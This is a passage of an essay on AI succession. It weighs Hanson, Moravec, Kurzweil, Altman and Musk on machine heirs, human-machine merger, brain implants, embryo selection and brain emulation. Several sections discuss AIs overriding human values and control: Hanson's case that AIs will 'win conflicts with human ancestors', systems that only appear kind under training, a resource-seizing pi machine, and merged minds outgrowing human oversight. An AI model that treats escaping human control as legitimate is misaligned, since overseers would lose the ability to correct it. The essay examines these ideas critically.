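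Hanson and Moravec disagree about control. Moravec wanted the machines that served us to enjoy their bondage, at least until others escaped. Hanson describes the demand for fully "aligned" AI as a demand for minds that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". He sees letting such descendants choose what to become as part of indulging them.

### A translator's will

Suppose a seventy-year-old translator wants to use Hanson's criteria to decide who should inherit her house and savings. The first candidate is her granddaughter, and the second is an emulation of herself that she could pay for. The third is a language model, a program that learned to write by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human text, including the novels she translated. The fourth is a machine that an engineer built with one arbitrary aim, to compute as many digits of pi as it can. It has taught itself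 physics, engineering and English because these help it get more computers.

The granddaughter has about a quarter of her grandmother's genes and some of her habits. She needs the money and is unlikely to harm anyone else's descendants. She could have children, but they would need air, food and many years of care, so her line could spread only where those are available.

The emulation would have nearly all of the translator's features, which no child could have. It would need her support badly, because it could not run without a computer. It could also spread by copying itself as often as the hardware allowed, but a thousand copies of a good translator might leave the granddaughter without work.

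The language model has inherited a great deal from humanity but almost nothing from the translator, because her novels are a tiny part of its training data. The company that runs it doesn't need her savings. The model might help the granddaughter or compete with her. It is easy to copy, but like Hanson's novel it still depends on people, who supply its chips and electricity and do much of the work on its next version.

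The pi machine has inherited human science and a human language. It needs help only at the start. It would turn everyone's houses into computers if it could, so it does the most harm but might also spread furthest.

The emulation probably ranks first by these criteria, and the language model does well only if humanity as a whole is making the will. The pi machine is harder to rank because it has the worst record on harm but the best prospects for spreading, and Hanson does not say how much each criterion should count. He would presumably reject the pi machine because of the harm, but his criterion covers only harm to other descendants. It leaves out harm to the translator herself, although people's main worry about replacement is whether machines would harm the people who made them.

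### Whether descent is a reason to care

Hanson doesn't ask anyone to cherish the pebbles, so his own account implies that a descendant must also inherit features that matter. If astronomers found a distant species that had by chance developed friendship, music and jokes very like ours, most people would probably rather leave the galaxy to that species than to the pi machine, though only the machine descends from us. If so, these people care about the friendship and the music, and value descent mainly as the usual way of passing such things on.

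Readers who commented on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* made related objections. One doubted that people give moral weight to descendants as such, since people are attached to particular individuals and to traits that humans share. Another said that very few evolutionary biologists would accept Hanson's use of "descendants". Hanson can reply that he has defined his term, but a definition doesn't change anyone's feelings. If a court ruled that the legal meaning of "child" included companies, founders would not start to feel like parents to their companies.

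*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on On Memetics, argues that Hanson conflates several lines of inheritance. His Quillette article defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour, which makes culture a kind of gene. The post replies that a human carries many lineages, each with its own generations. AIs would continue the cultural lineage, but the DNA lineage might end. Objecting to this is therefore not an evolutionary mistake, because one of the person's lineages is competing with another. The post adds that Hanson's definition would also make the gut bacteria we excrete our descendants, though nobody feels obliged to indulge them.

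The same blog page argues that this competition is already under way and explains falling birth rates. People used to get many of their ideas from their families, so ideas did better when families had children. Now most ideas come from elsewhere and can spread even if the people who hold them have no children. Falling birth rates also have other explanations, such as contraception and the cost of raising a family. But if the theory is even partly right, machine heirs would be less like the joint offspring of our genes and our culture than like the winners of a competition between them.

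Hanson argues against this kind of loyalty to one lineage by comparing AI to space settlement. He says it would be a mistake to stop anyone from leaving Earth for fear that space settlers might one day outnumber the people on Earth and kill them, because no space people exist yet and today's parents could be the ancestors of either group. In his view, AIs would likewise be our descendants, expanding into "mind-space", the range of possible minds. He makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. That exception is small for space but very large for AI, because everyone's biological grandchildren would be less suited to mind-space than the machines.

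In *On Evolved Values*, he also predicts what evolved beings will come to care about. If someone does something altruistic, such as building a useful bridge, and this reduces the long-term reproduction of whatever in them led them to do it, such actions will become rarer among descendants. In the end, he argues, "we will mainly value reproduction". He may be right about who will be common in the future, but the translator was asking whom to leave her house to, and learning that a preference will spread doesn't oblige her or anyone else to share it.

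### Whether parents die out when children arrive

Moravec's comparison with generations is right in one respect, because everyone now alive will die and be replaced, and we don't call this extinction. If people gradually stopped having biological children because they preferred to raise machines, no one would be killed, and the last humans might die of old age among heirs they loved.

But children don't usually cause their parents' deaths. Parents die of age or illness, often after sharing decades with their children, and a couple who have one child can still have another. When some adults never have children, other people's children also carry on human life, with its bodies, childhoods and families. After the takeover that Moravec described to Platt, no one could have another human child. Even in evolution, a new kind does not have to eliminate the old one; wolves still exist alongside dogs.

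The speed of replacement also matters. Ageing gives people time to hand things over to the next generation, whereas a swift machine takeover of the planet could kill a five-year-old along with her grandparents. Moravec can still argue, perhaps correctly, that humanity's culture would continue, but the child's parents would not accept that the machines had taken her place in the way that she was going to take theirs.

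Hanson does not think the human line is safe without AI either. According to the notes for an episode of The Trajectory, a podcast about possible successors to humanity, he expects that unless our civilisation changes course, it will collapse and a more adaptive one will replace it. If he is right, people who refuse machine heirs may not get the long line of human descendants they want. That is a reason to prepare for a collapse, and possibly to keep other heirs in reserve, but those heirs would not need to displace anyone.

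### What human writing passes on

Both men's arguments depend on machines inheriting values as well as knowledge. Hanson says in the Quillette article that humans are giving AIs tendencies to express and value love, laughter, art, law, democracy and liberty, and that these AIs will tend to pass those tendencies on when they help build better AIs.

A language model could write movingly about friendship without valuing it. Human writing includes love letters and ransom notes, and a program that learns to predict all of it has to be able to produce either. Similarly, an actor who plays Iago every night learns how a malicious man talks without becoming malicious himself. A model's makers can train it further to behave kindly, and it may then do so in nearly every case they test. But their tests can't easily distinguish a system that cares about people from one that acts as though it does because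 training rewarded that behavior. The two might behave differently only when kindness required sacrifice and nobody could enforce it.

Moravec was inclined to dismiss this distinction. He told Platt that a robot would say "I don't like to bump into things" as a compact way of reporting a negative signal, and he asked how we could prove that a robot which claims to be conscious isn't. Leithauser noticed that in *Mind Children* Moravec first puts "pain" and "pleasure" in quotation marks, as names for a robot's messages about trouble and success, and then drops the marks as if the words meant what they mean for people. Hanson's definition of genes goes further, since it covers only what codes for behaviour. If behaviour is all that anyone inherits, a machine that behaves lovingly has inherited love. But the definition assumes that behaviour is enough, which is the point in dispute, so someone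 who wants an heir that can actually enjoy music has no reason to accept it.

Even behaviour might not last once machines began to design other machines. Today's developers reward AIs for pleasing people because people are the customers, but in Moravec's story those customers eventually disappear. His ex-companies would rarely meet situations in which their built-in laws applied, and the laws would fade as the machines altered themselves. He expected decency to survive anyway, because immortal beings with excellent memories would need good reputations to trade. This could well make them honest with one another, but it would give them little reason to be kind to retired humans, who would have nothing to sell and whose opinions would not affect anyone's reputation.

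Hanson's strongest reply applies even if machines don't keep our values. In *AI is Acceleration*, he points out that descendants have consistently changed their priorities and norms, even when their ancestors disapproved, and that ancestors still made great sacrifices for them. He argues that we should expect AIs to change their values too and to "win conflicts with human ancestors", and that we could prevent this only if ancestors gained unprecedented powers over their descendants.

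Many people who accept change in their own families will find this uncomfortable. Few of us expect to share the values of our biological descendants ten thousand years from now, and few of us want to control them. Someone who accepts those descendants but rejects machines with exactly the same values needs to give a reason other than values.

But the reply also weakens some of Hanson's earlier reassurance. If AIs are worth indulging because they inherit so much from us, it matters how much of it they keep. Human values have so far changed within limits, since every generation has had human bodies, begun life as helpless infants and needed other people. When the young won their arguments with the old, the old usually lost their authority and some of their customs, but they usually survived and could still spend time with their grandchildren.

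## Ray Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines

Moravec wanted people to accept machines as their heirs. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built an early machine for reading print aloud to blind people, also expects machine intelligence to surpass biological intelligence, but he doesn't think machines have to replace us. In his view, people will connect their brains to computers and keep enlarging the machine part until they become superhuman minds themselves. Vinge had hoped for something like this but came to doubt it, while Kurzweil has defended the idea for a quarter of a century with little loss of confidence.

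In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil imagined a 2099 in which no clear line separates humans from computers. Some people run entirely as software, while others keep their neurons and add implants. Those who refuse implants can no longer hold a meaningful conversation with those who have them. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presents the merger as a stage in evolution and divides history into six epochs. In the four so far, matter gave rise to life, life to brains, and brains to technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, the merged intelligence spreads through the universe. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045 by extending growth curves for computing. He kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expects the merger to multiply human intelligence millions of times over.

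### Extra layers for the brain

Kurzweil's merger needs devices inside the head. In his 2005 book these are nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell that would travel through the brain's smallest blood vessels, exchange signals with nearby neurons and communicate wirelessly with computers outside. By 2024 he was describing a link between outside computers and the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain where much of our abstract thinking happens. The computers would act as further layers on top of the neocortex. If a person needed an idea, the neocortex would send the computers a request, and the answer would come back as a thought instead of words on a screen.

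Nobody has built anything like this. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed guests was a mock-up. Kurzweil told the guests that he ultimately wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain, because a separate device slows our access to AI. Even if Subsense succeeds, its particles will be far simpler than robots that compute and communicate on their own.

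Forecasts of this technology have been wrong before. According to The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in 2005 to stay alive until the 2010s, when he expected technologies to reverse ageing. They did not arrive. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas wrote in 2009 that medical nanorobots might arrive during the 2020s, and that looks unlikely too. The neuroscientist David Linden doubted that the brain has room for nanobots to move about. Delays do not rule out a merger, but if superhuman machines arrive first, people will be asking to join minds that already function without them.

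### What would make the result human

In a passage that The American Scholar quotes, Kurzweil writes that such a mind would keep one human trait, our species' urge to extend its "physical and mental reach" beyond its current limits. By this standard, giving up our present bodies and brains could be a very human thing to do.

The standard fits too many things, including the machine in the last section whose only goal was to compute digits of pi. That machine also extended its physical and mental reach, and it would have turned our houses into computers to extend it further. The standard also doesn't fit the many people who don't want to exceed their limitations and would like to keep the same garden and the same friends for as long as they can.

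The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks limits are part of what makes us human. For him, a dignified life includes the love of beauty, the practice of moral virtue and the gift of children. The American Scholar criticizes Kass for trusting his feelings of repugnance, since most people once felt the same way about homosexuality and mixed marriages. But a reader can reject his argument from repugnance and still find that his list describes the people she knows better than Kurzweil's single trait does.

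Kurzweil's better reason is that every merged mind would begin as a particular person and continue without interruption. Moravec's robots could be our descendants only through culture, whereas a merged mind would keep a person's own memories, such as learning to read. Kurzweil also expects the machine part to develop within human society and reflect its values. Whether he can claim that the person is still there depends on what happens as the machine part grows.

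### The shrinking biological share

Suppose a man joins his brain to a machine of equal capacity. His biological part stays the same, and the machine part doubles every year. After n years, the biological share of his mind is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). It falls to a third after one year, 3% after five, and just under 0.1% after ten. After twenty years it is about one part in a million, which is roughly what Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 implies. The woman in an earlier example, who doubled her mind once a century, needed a thousand years to get as far as this man gets in ten.

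The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If the machine part doubles every two years, his biological share falls to 0.1% after twenty years instead of ten. If the machine part starts with only a hundredth of his brain's capacity, this happens about seven years later. He can avoid it only by stopping the growth or by finding a way to make the biological part grow as fast.

Kurzweil accepts that the nonbiological part of us will come to predominate, but he argues that a person is a pattern rather than a particular collection of matter. Our bodies constantly replace their molecules, yet we remain the same people. He compares a person to the pattern that water makes in a stream as it rushes past the rocks. If the change is gradual enough, he sees no moment at which the person stops existing and something else begins.

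The argument that a person is a pattern, like a stream that keeps its shape while its water changes, works best when the new material does the same job as the old, as in thought experiments where surgeons replace neurons one at a time with artificial ones. But the person Kurzweil describes also grows, and the original pattern may be impossible to find in a vastly larger mind.

On the other hand, capacity is a poor measure of who someone is. Most of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Damage there can leave a person unsteady but recognisably themselves, while a much smaller injury behind the forehead can change their character. So the last, biological 0.1% could contain everything that matters about a person, if the machine part serves it as the cerebellum serves the rest of the brain.

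We would learn more about whether a merged person has survived by watching what happens when his human and machine parts disagree. Suppose that ten years after the operation, he wants to spend Sunday with his sister, but the machine part calculates that he would gain more from doing something else. If he goes anyway, and the machine part helps him find a present for her, he has survived and the machine is his tool. If he no longer feels like going and can't tell why, something has begun to replace him, even though nobody has died and he would deny it.

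Suppose a stroke then destroys the biological part, and the man's sister and friends notice no difference. Kurzweil would say that the man had safely moved into the machine part. A sceptic would say that he had stopped affecting his own behaviour some years before. Both would have predicted that nobody would notice, so this evidence cannot show which of them is right.

Kurzweil also argues that evolution has added to our minds in this way before. The neocortex grew on top of older parts of the brain and gave us language and art, and people don't think of it as having replaced the animal they were. But it overrides the drives of the older parts fairly often, for example when people fast or use contraception. The arrangement has probably stayed stable because the neocortex can't survive without the older parts, which also supply its hunger, fear and affection. A machine part could be copied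 and could keep running after the body died, so it would have much less reason to serve the older parts' needs.

### Why Altman and Musk want a merger

Several people with the money to attempt a merger have argued for one, and they rely less on human nature than on the danger of being left behind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so he would rather have one team whose members all care about one another. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guesses, humans will be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

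Altman writes that humans will be the first species to design its own descendants. He uses "merge" loosely, so it could mean putting electrodes in the brain or all of us becoming close friends with a chatbot. Friends still have separate minds, so friendship doesn't remove the rivalry that worries him. Electrodes might not remove it either, because humans already belong to one species and still fight over who should lead it, and an AI that had merged with one person would have to compete with AIs that hadn't merged with anyone.

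Altman also thinks the merge has already begun. "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," he writes, and he admits that he finds it very hard to resist what the algorithms push him to do. On his account, the machines in this merger already have more control than the humans, even without surgery to join them.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the outcome Altman hopes for would mean the extinction of our species. In the taxonomic sense, this would be true if everybody merged and the biological parts eventually disappeared, though Altman could reply that nobody need die. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasts this with the 2017 essay. The two statements are compatible if a merger only augments people, which Altman would need to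 prove.

Some of the disagreement is about whether we have a choice. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) objects that Altman presents the near future as fate. He does say the process probably can't be stopped, but he ends by calling for worldwide coordination, which would be pointless if nobody could change anything. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more cautiously that people will find it hard to keep collective control of the world unless they merge with machines faster. This treats the merger as a way to keep control, so we can ask whether it would work.

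Elon Musk's answer is to increase bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry per second. Neuralink, the implant company he co-founded, talks of raising the bandwidth between people and machines until people reach a symbiosis with AI. On this view, we think quickly but can express our thoughts only by speaking or typing, so we would be far too slow as partners for an AI. Musk expects implants to do more than repair injuries. *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, from IBTimes UK, quotes him looking forward to "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically".

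Altman has since co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence. Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first round and plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. It has no published results in people. OpenAI expects AI to interpret a user's intent from limited and noisy brain signals. This would make a weak connection more useful, but the more the AI has to guess, the more of the message comes from the AI.

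### What the implants can do

By late November 2026, more than thirty people had received a Neuralink implant, up from 21 in January. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed the company to begin the kind of large trial that usually precedes a request for approval. ALS progressively destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and a successful trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell it.

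A surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. Software learns which patterns of brain activity go with which intended movements, and moves a cursor to match. New users begin by trying to move a hand. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. This is the best evidence so far for Kurzweil's claim that a device can come to feel like part of the person, although experienced drivers describe their cars in a similar way.

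Researchers measure the speed of a connection between a brain and a computer in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Picking one of 32 equally likely squares on a screen conveys five bits, so someone who picks two correct squares per second transmits ten bits per second. Neuralink says that people without disabilities manage eight to ten bits per second with a mouse and that several of its users have reached that range. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one of them, Nick, passed ten within his first week. Other users have typed up to forty words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers. These are the company's own figures for some of its most successful users.

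This is a wonderful result for someone who can't move, but it is weak evidence that people could keep up with machines, because it shows only that an implant can match a hand. The rate has also grown slowly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* describes a 2017 Stanford study in which three people with earlier implants reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. The tasks may not be strictly comparable, but the best rate has risen about threefold in nine years. If it had doubled every year, like the machine part in the calculation above, it would be above 1,800 bits per second. Musk has predicted that his users will beat the old records by orders of magnitude, which may happen but hasn't yet.

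The connection between brain and computer also runs mostly one way. Neuralink's cursor implant reads the movements a person intends to make, but it doesn't send ideas to the brain. Kurzweil's merger would require information to flow in both directions, and would require access to abstract thought rather than to the part of the brain that moves an arm.

### Ten bits per second

The best users may have stopped near the speed of an ordinary hand because of a more general limit on human behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about ten bits per second, while our senses take in about a billion. For example, a very fast typist at 120 words a minute types ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. By the same reckoning, Neuralink's forty words a minute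 is a little over three bits per second.

The total counts only differences that affect the task, so it includes which key a typist hits but not how hard. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube. She makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn, while her fingers, her reflexes and the cube's mechanism handle thousands of details that she never has to choose. Ten bits per second therefore measures how fast she decides, not everything her brain does.

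If the limit is how fast people can decide, a better connection between brain and computer won't remove it. A thousand times as many electrodes would read the next decision more accurately, but the person wouldn't make it any sooner. Jiang relays Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that typing through an extremely capable Neuralink might be about as fast as talking on the phone.

All the measurements behind the estimate come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that the body holds back. Jiang treats the size of any such stream as an open question. Matt Angle of Paradromics, another implant company, puts the limit higher. His *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes human behaviour as staying consistently below fifty bits per second. Angle has a commercial interest in a high figure,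 but even fifty is far below the five million bits per second that a high-definition video stream uses (Zimmer, 2024).

His company has also reported a much faster connection. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) played very short tones to two sheep and recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound. A program used 421 channels of activity to work out which tone each sheep had just heard, averaging 202 bits per second in one sheep and 230 in the other. This shows that electrodes can read far more than ten bits per second from a brain. But the information came from a loudspeaker, and the sheep didn't have to decide anything. Reading more signals from the brain is useful for prediction and may help an implant make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't follow that anybody could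 speak twenty times faster.

Ten bits per second adds up to 576,000 bits in a sixteen-hour day, about as much as the text of a 100,000-word novel. That is enough to run a human life, but it limits how closely a person can supervise the machine part of a merged mind. Suppose the man whose machine part doubles in capacity every year can at first approve everything it decides. If its decisions double at the same rate, his share of the decisions shrinks as fast as his share of the capacity. After ten years he can approve about one decision in a thousand and has to trust the machine part with the others.

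A machine could avoid being held to a person's pace by acting directly on what it reads in their brain, without waiting for approval. Jiang explains that this is risky because a word can be active in someone's language areas when it is only one of several they might say, and people can prepare an action and then cancel it. A machine that acted on everything it could read would carry out a person's passing impulses along with their decisions. If it waited for the person to confirm what they meant, it would be slowed to their pace again.

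A person can control something through a slow connection. A taxi passenger directs the driver across a city by giving one address, because the driver knows the streets and wants to be paid. A person merged with an enormous machine could direct it in the same way, if it understood what she wanted and reliably did it. But such a machine would serve her just as well on a desk, and connecting a machine that lacked those qualities to her brain would not make it any safer. The higher bandwidth Musk wants therefore does little for the problem of keeping control, which Good had hoped a docile machine would solve for us.

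### Choosing embryos

People could also try to keep up with machines by changing their children instead of their own brains. A few gene-edited children have already been born. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The American Scholar recounts that the news was condemned worldwide and that he was later sentenced to three years in prison.

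Choosing among embryos is more common and less dramatic. A clinic reads the DNA of the embryos from a round of IVF and gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* notes that patients in some countries can already buy this screening. Most of the research concerns disease. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that the benefit depends on how parents use the scores. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) saw few benefits in selecting on traits that depend on many genes in their commentary on that paper, *What's the use?* Companies can also score traits such as educational attainment, but *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies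 do not consider the method ready for clinics.

Suppose parents select embryos for IQ using a genetic score that accounts for 5% of the variation in IQ across a population. About half of the genetic variation lies between siblings, which leaves 2.5% for the parents to choose from. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the embryos' scores would have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.025, or about 2.4 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so parents who chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos could expect to gain three to four points over choosing at random.

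Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten would raise the expected gain only to about six IQ points. A more accurate genetic score would help more: a hypothetical score that captured half the variation in IQ would give eleven or twelve points with ten embryos. The true gain today could easily be smaller than calculated here, because real scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, and many couples have fewer than ten healthy embryos.

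A gain of four IQ points is within the range by which one person's results can vary between tests. It also doesn't measure how much closer a child would come to a superhuman machine, because IQ ranks people only against other people.

If parents choose an embryo at the end of 2026, their child will be born in 2027 and turn eighteen in 2045, the year of Kurzweil's singularity. If the machine part of a person doubled every year, it would grow about 260,000-fold over that childhood. Selecting again in the next generation would take another twenty years or more. Yet nobody would doubt that the child was her parents' descendant, because she would have their genes and a human childhood, and with enough luck they could have conceived her without the clinic.

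## Emulated minds and whether a copied person survives

A child born from a selected embryo will still think no faster than her parents, but an emulation of a human brain could think as fast as its hardware allowed and copy itself whenever it could pay for another machine. An emulation would therefore have a better chance of keeping up with AI. People disagree about whether it would be the person whose brain was scanned or a new person who remembers being them.

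### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the standard plan for building an emulated mind, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop in Oxford the year before. In their terms, a simulation only has to reproduce what a system does, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of that behavior.

Technicians would start by preserving the brain with chemicals, cutting it into extremely thin slices and scanning them with electron microscopes. The workshop's participants thought the images would have to show details as small as 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less. Software would then trace each fibre through the stack of images, find the synapses where one neuron signals to another, and estimate how each synapse and neuron behaves. A computer would use this data to simulate, moment by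 moment, how every part of the brain affects the others, while exchanging signals with a simulated body or a robot.

Emulating a brain would not require knowing why it is organised as it is. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares the task to moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer can do this without understanding the program if she understands the language it is written in.

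The plan assumes that the brain has a level below which the details don't matter, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Someone who emulates an old computer, for example, can track only the bits and ignore the electric currents in its chips. Nobody knows where the brain's level is or whether it has one, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible without it. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that it lay somewhere between a network of simplified neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each small compartment of each cell. By the roadmap's estimates, the more detailed model needs ten million times as much computing power as the simpler one. Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if a model of the neurons' electrical behaviour is enough.

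### From flies to people

Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008, researchers still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically. A wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected, but not how they respond to the signals they receive.

Researchers have since mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. In June 2026 Nature published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that behaviour is centrally controlled, because local circuits across the nervous system work together to coordinate it. Copying only the brain might therefore leave out some of what makes the animal act as it does.

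The boldest claim of brain emulation so far came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. The Decoder reported the claim under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and millions of people saw posts about an uploaded fly.

The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a brain model with very simple neurons and about 50 million connections, which exchanges signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon uses a handful of them to steer walking routines that engineers had trained separately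 to imitate real flies.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that the body is so well trained that it could look like a fly even if a random signal generator replaced the brain. Carboncopies itself wants brain emulation to succeed. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the positions of the steering wheel and pedals. That is a reasonable way to predict the path, but it reveals little about the driver, which is what a person who wants to survive as an upload cares about.

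Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested a better test, in which researchers would train an animal before scanning it, then check whether its emulation still had the trained response. Eon describes no such test. Its fly is a model of flies in general, so no particular fly has a claim to have survived in it.

Mammals are much harder. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse would require running twenty electron microscopes for about five years. The imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion.

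A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. At the same price per neuron, checking a map of one person's brain would cost roughly $9–26 trillion. Nobody will pay that, so human emulation has to wait until software can produce maps that need far less checking.

Even a perfect map of a brain would not be enough to emulate it. The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says experimental data is the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and notes that nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. It describes faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons as increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade. The full report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

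Human emulation is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Sandberg's earlier computer model, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), gave a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. These dates are guesses. No one has yet produced a convincing emulation of a fly, and a person has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly.

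### Hanson's economy of copies

Emulations would be cheap to copy, and in 1994 Hanson worked out how this might affect everyone else. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once and repay a loan for its computer from its wages.

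As long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs, an uploaded lawyer has a reason to agree to another copy. Lawyers who refuse to copy themselves won't protect their wages if even a few others accept. Hanson expected pay to fall to the lowest wage that any uploaded lawyer would work for. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of the upload who accepted that wage. He thought billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost all the jobs in the economy.

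Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) extends this into a detailed picture of a society of emulations, or "ems", who displace humans in most jobs while the world economy doubles every few weeks. Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. Econlib (2016) accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still found the book's reasoning not very rigorous.

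The forecast also assumes that emulations arrive before human-level AI. In a talk about the book, Hanson said that experienced AI researchers typically thought their field had come 5–10% of the way to human abilities in twenty years. At that pace, getting all the way would take two to four centuries. AI has moved much faster since then. If programs can do a lawyer's work before anyone can scan a human brain, the copies may find few jobs left. But the mechanism still matters for judging succession, because it shows what could happen to most people even if all the successors began as humans.

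### A thousand lawyers

Suppose a city has 1,000 contract lawyers who each earn $100,000 a year. Their clients spend $100 million a year, and would still spend that much if lawyers became cheaper, because they would order more work. Three of the lawyers become uploads who are willing to copy themselves whenever a copy can cover its costs. Each copy costs $10,000 a year to run, including interest on the loan for its computer.

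As long as lawyers earn more than $10,000 a year, another copy can cover its costs, so the three keep copying themselves. They stop when 10,000 copies share the $100 million, which leaves each with $10,000. The other 997 lawyers are biological and lose their jobs, because they need $20,000 a year for food and rent and can't work for half that.

The city now has ten times as many lawyers, and each remembers one of only three human childhoods. If each copy had a vote, the copies would outvote the 997 by ten to one.

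Whether the 997 go hungry depends on what they own. If $3,000 of each copy's costs is interest, the lenders collect $30 million a year. Divided among the 997, that is about $30,000 each, which is more than they need, but they would get nothing if a foreign bank made the loans. Hanson therefore advised people to put their savings into shares and property, so that they would gain from the copies' work. He thought governments could tax the copies if people failed to prepare. He said those who didn't want to be copied should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

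Even this outcome depends on the copies continuing to respect property. Hanson argues that they would. He compares them to short people, who don't band together to kill tall people because they wouldn't know which group would be next and because some of their best friends are tall. He recommends integrating uploads fully into society so that such friendships can form. But he also describes tiny uploads who think 260 times faster than we do. They would experience a one-minute wait for a human's reply as more than four hours, which would make friendships hard to sustain.

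The copies' values would change too. Investors would lend to the uploads most likely to repay, so Hanson expected people who valued life "even when life is hard or short" to become common. Children would usually be a poor investment, because a copy of a trained adult is cheaper. Some uploads would regard the death of a recent copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Many people today would find little to value in such a world, although its inhabitants might be content.

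High scanning costs would make the inequality worse. If the first emulation costs trillions of dollars to produce and very little to copy, investors will copy the people they have already scanned. Hanson noticed that this gives the earliest uploads a strong advantage. So even if copying preserves a person completely, it might preserve only a few dozen of the world's billions of people.

### Chalmers's four outcomes

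In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers lists four possibilities for humans once much more intelligent machines exist: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans live on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps in a virtual world of their own. Under inferiority, they are lesser beings in a world shared with the machines. Under integration, they become superintelligent themselves.

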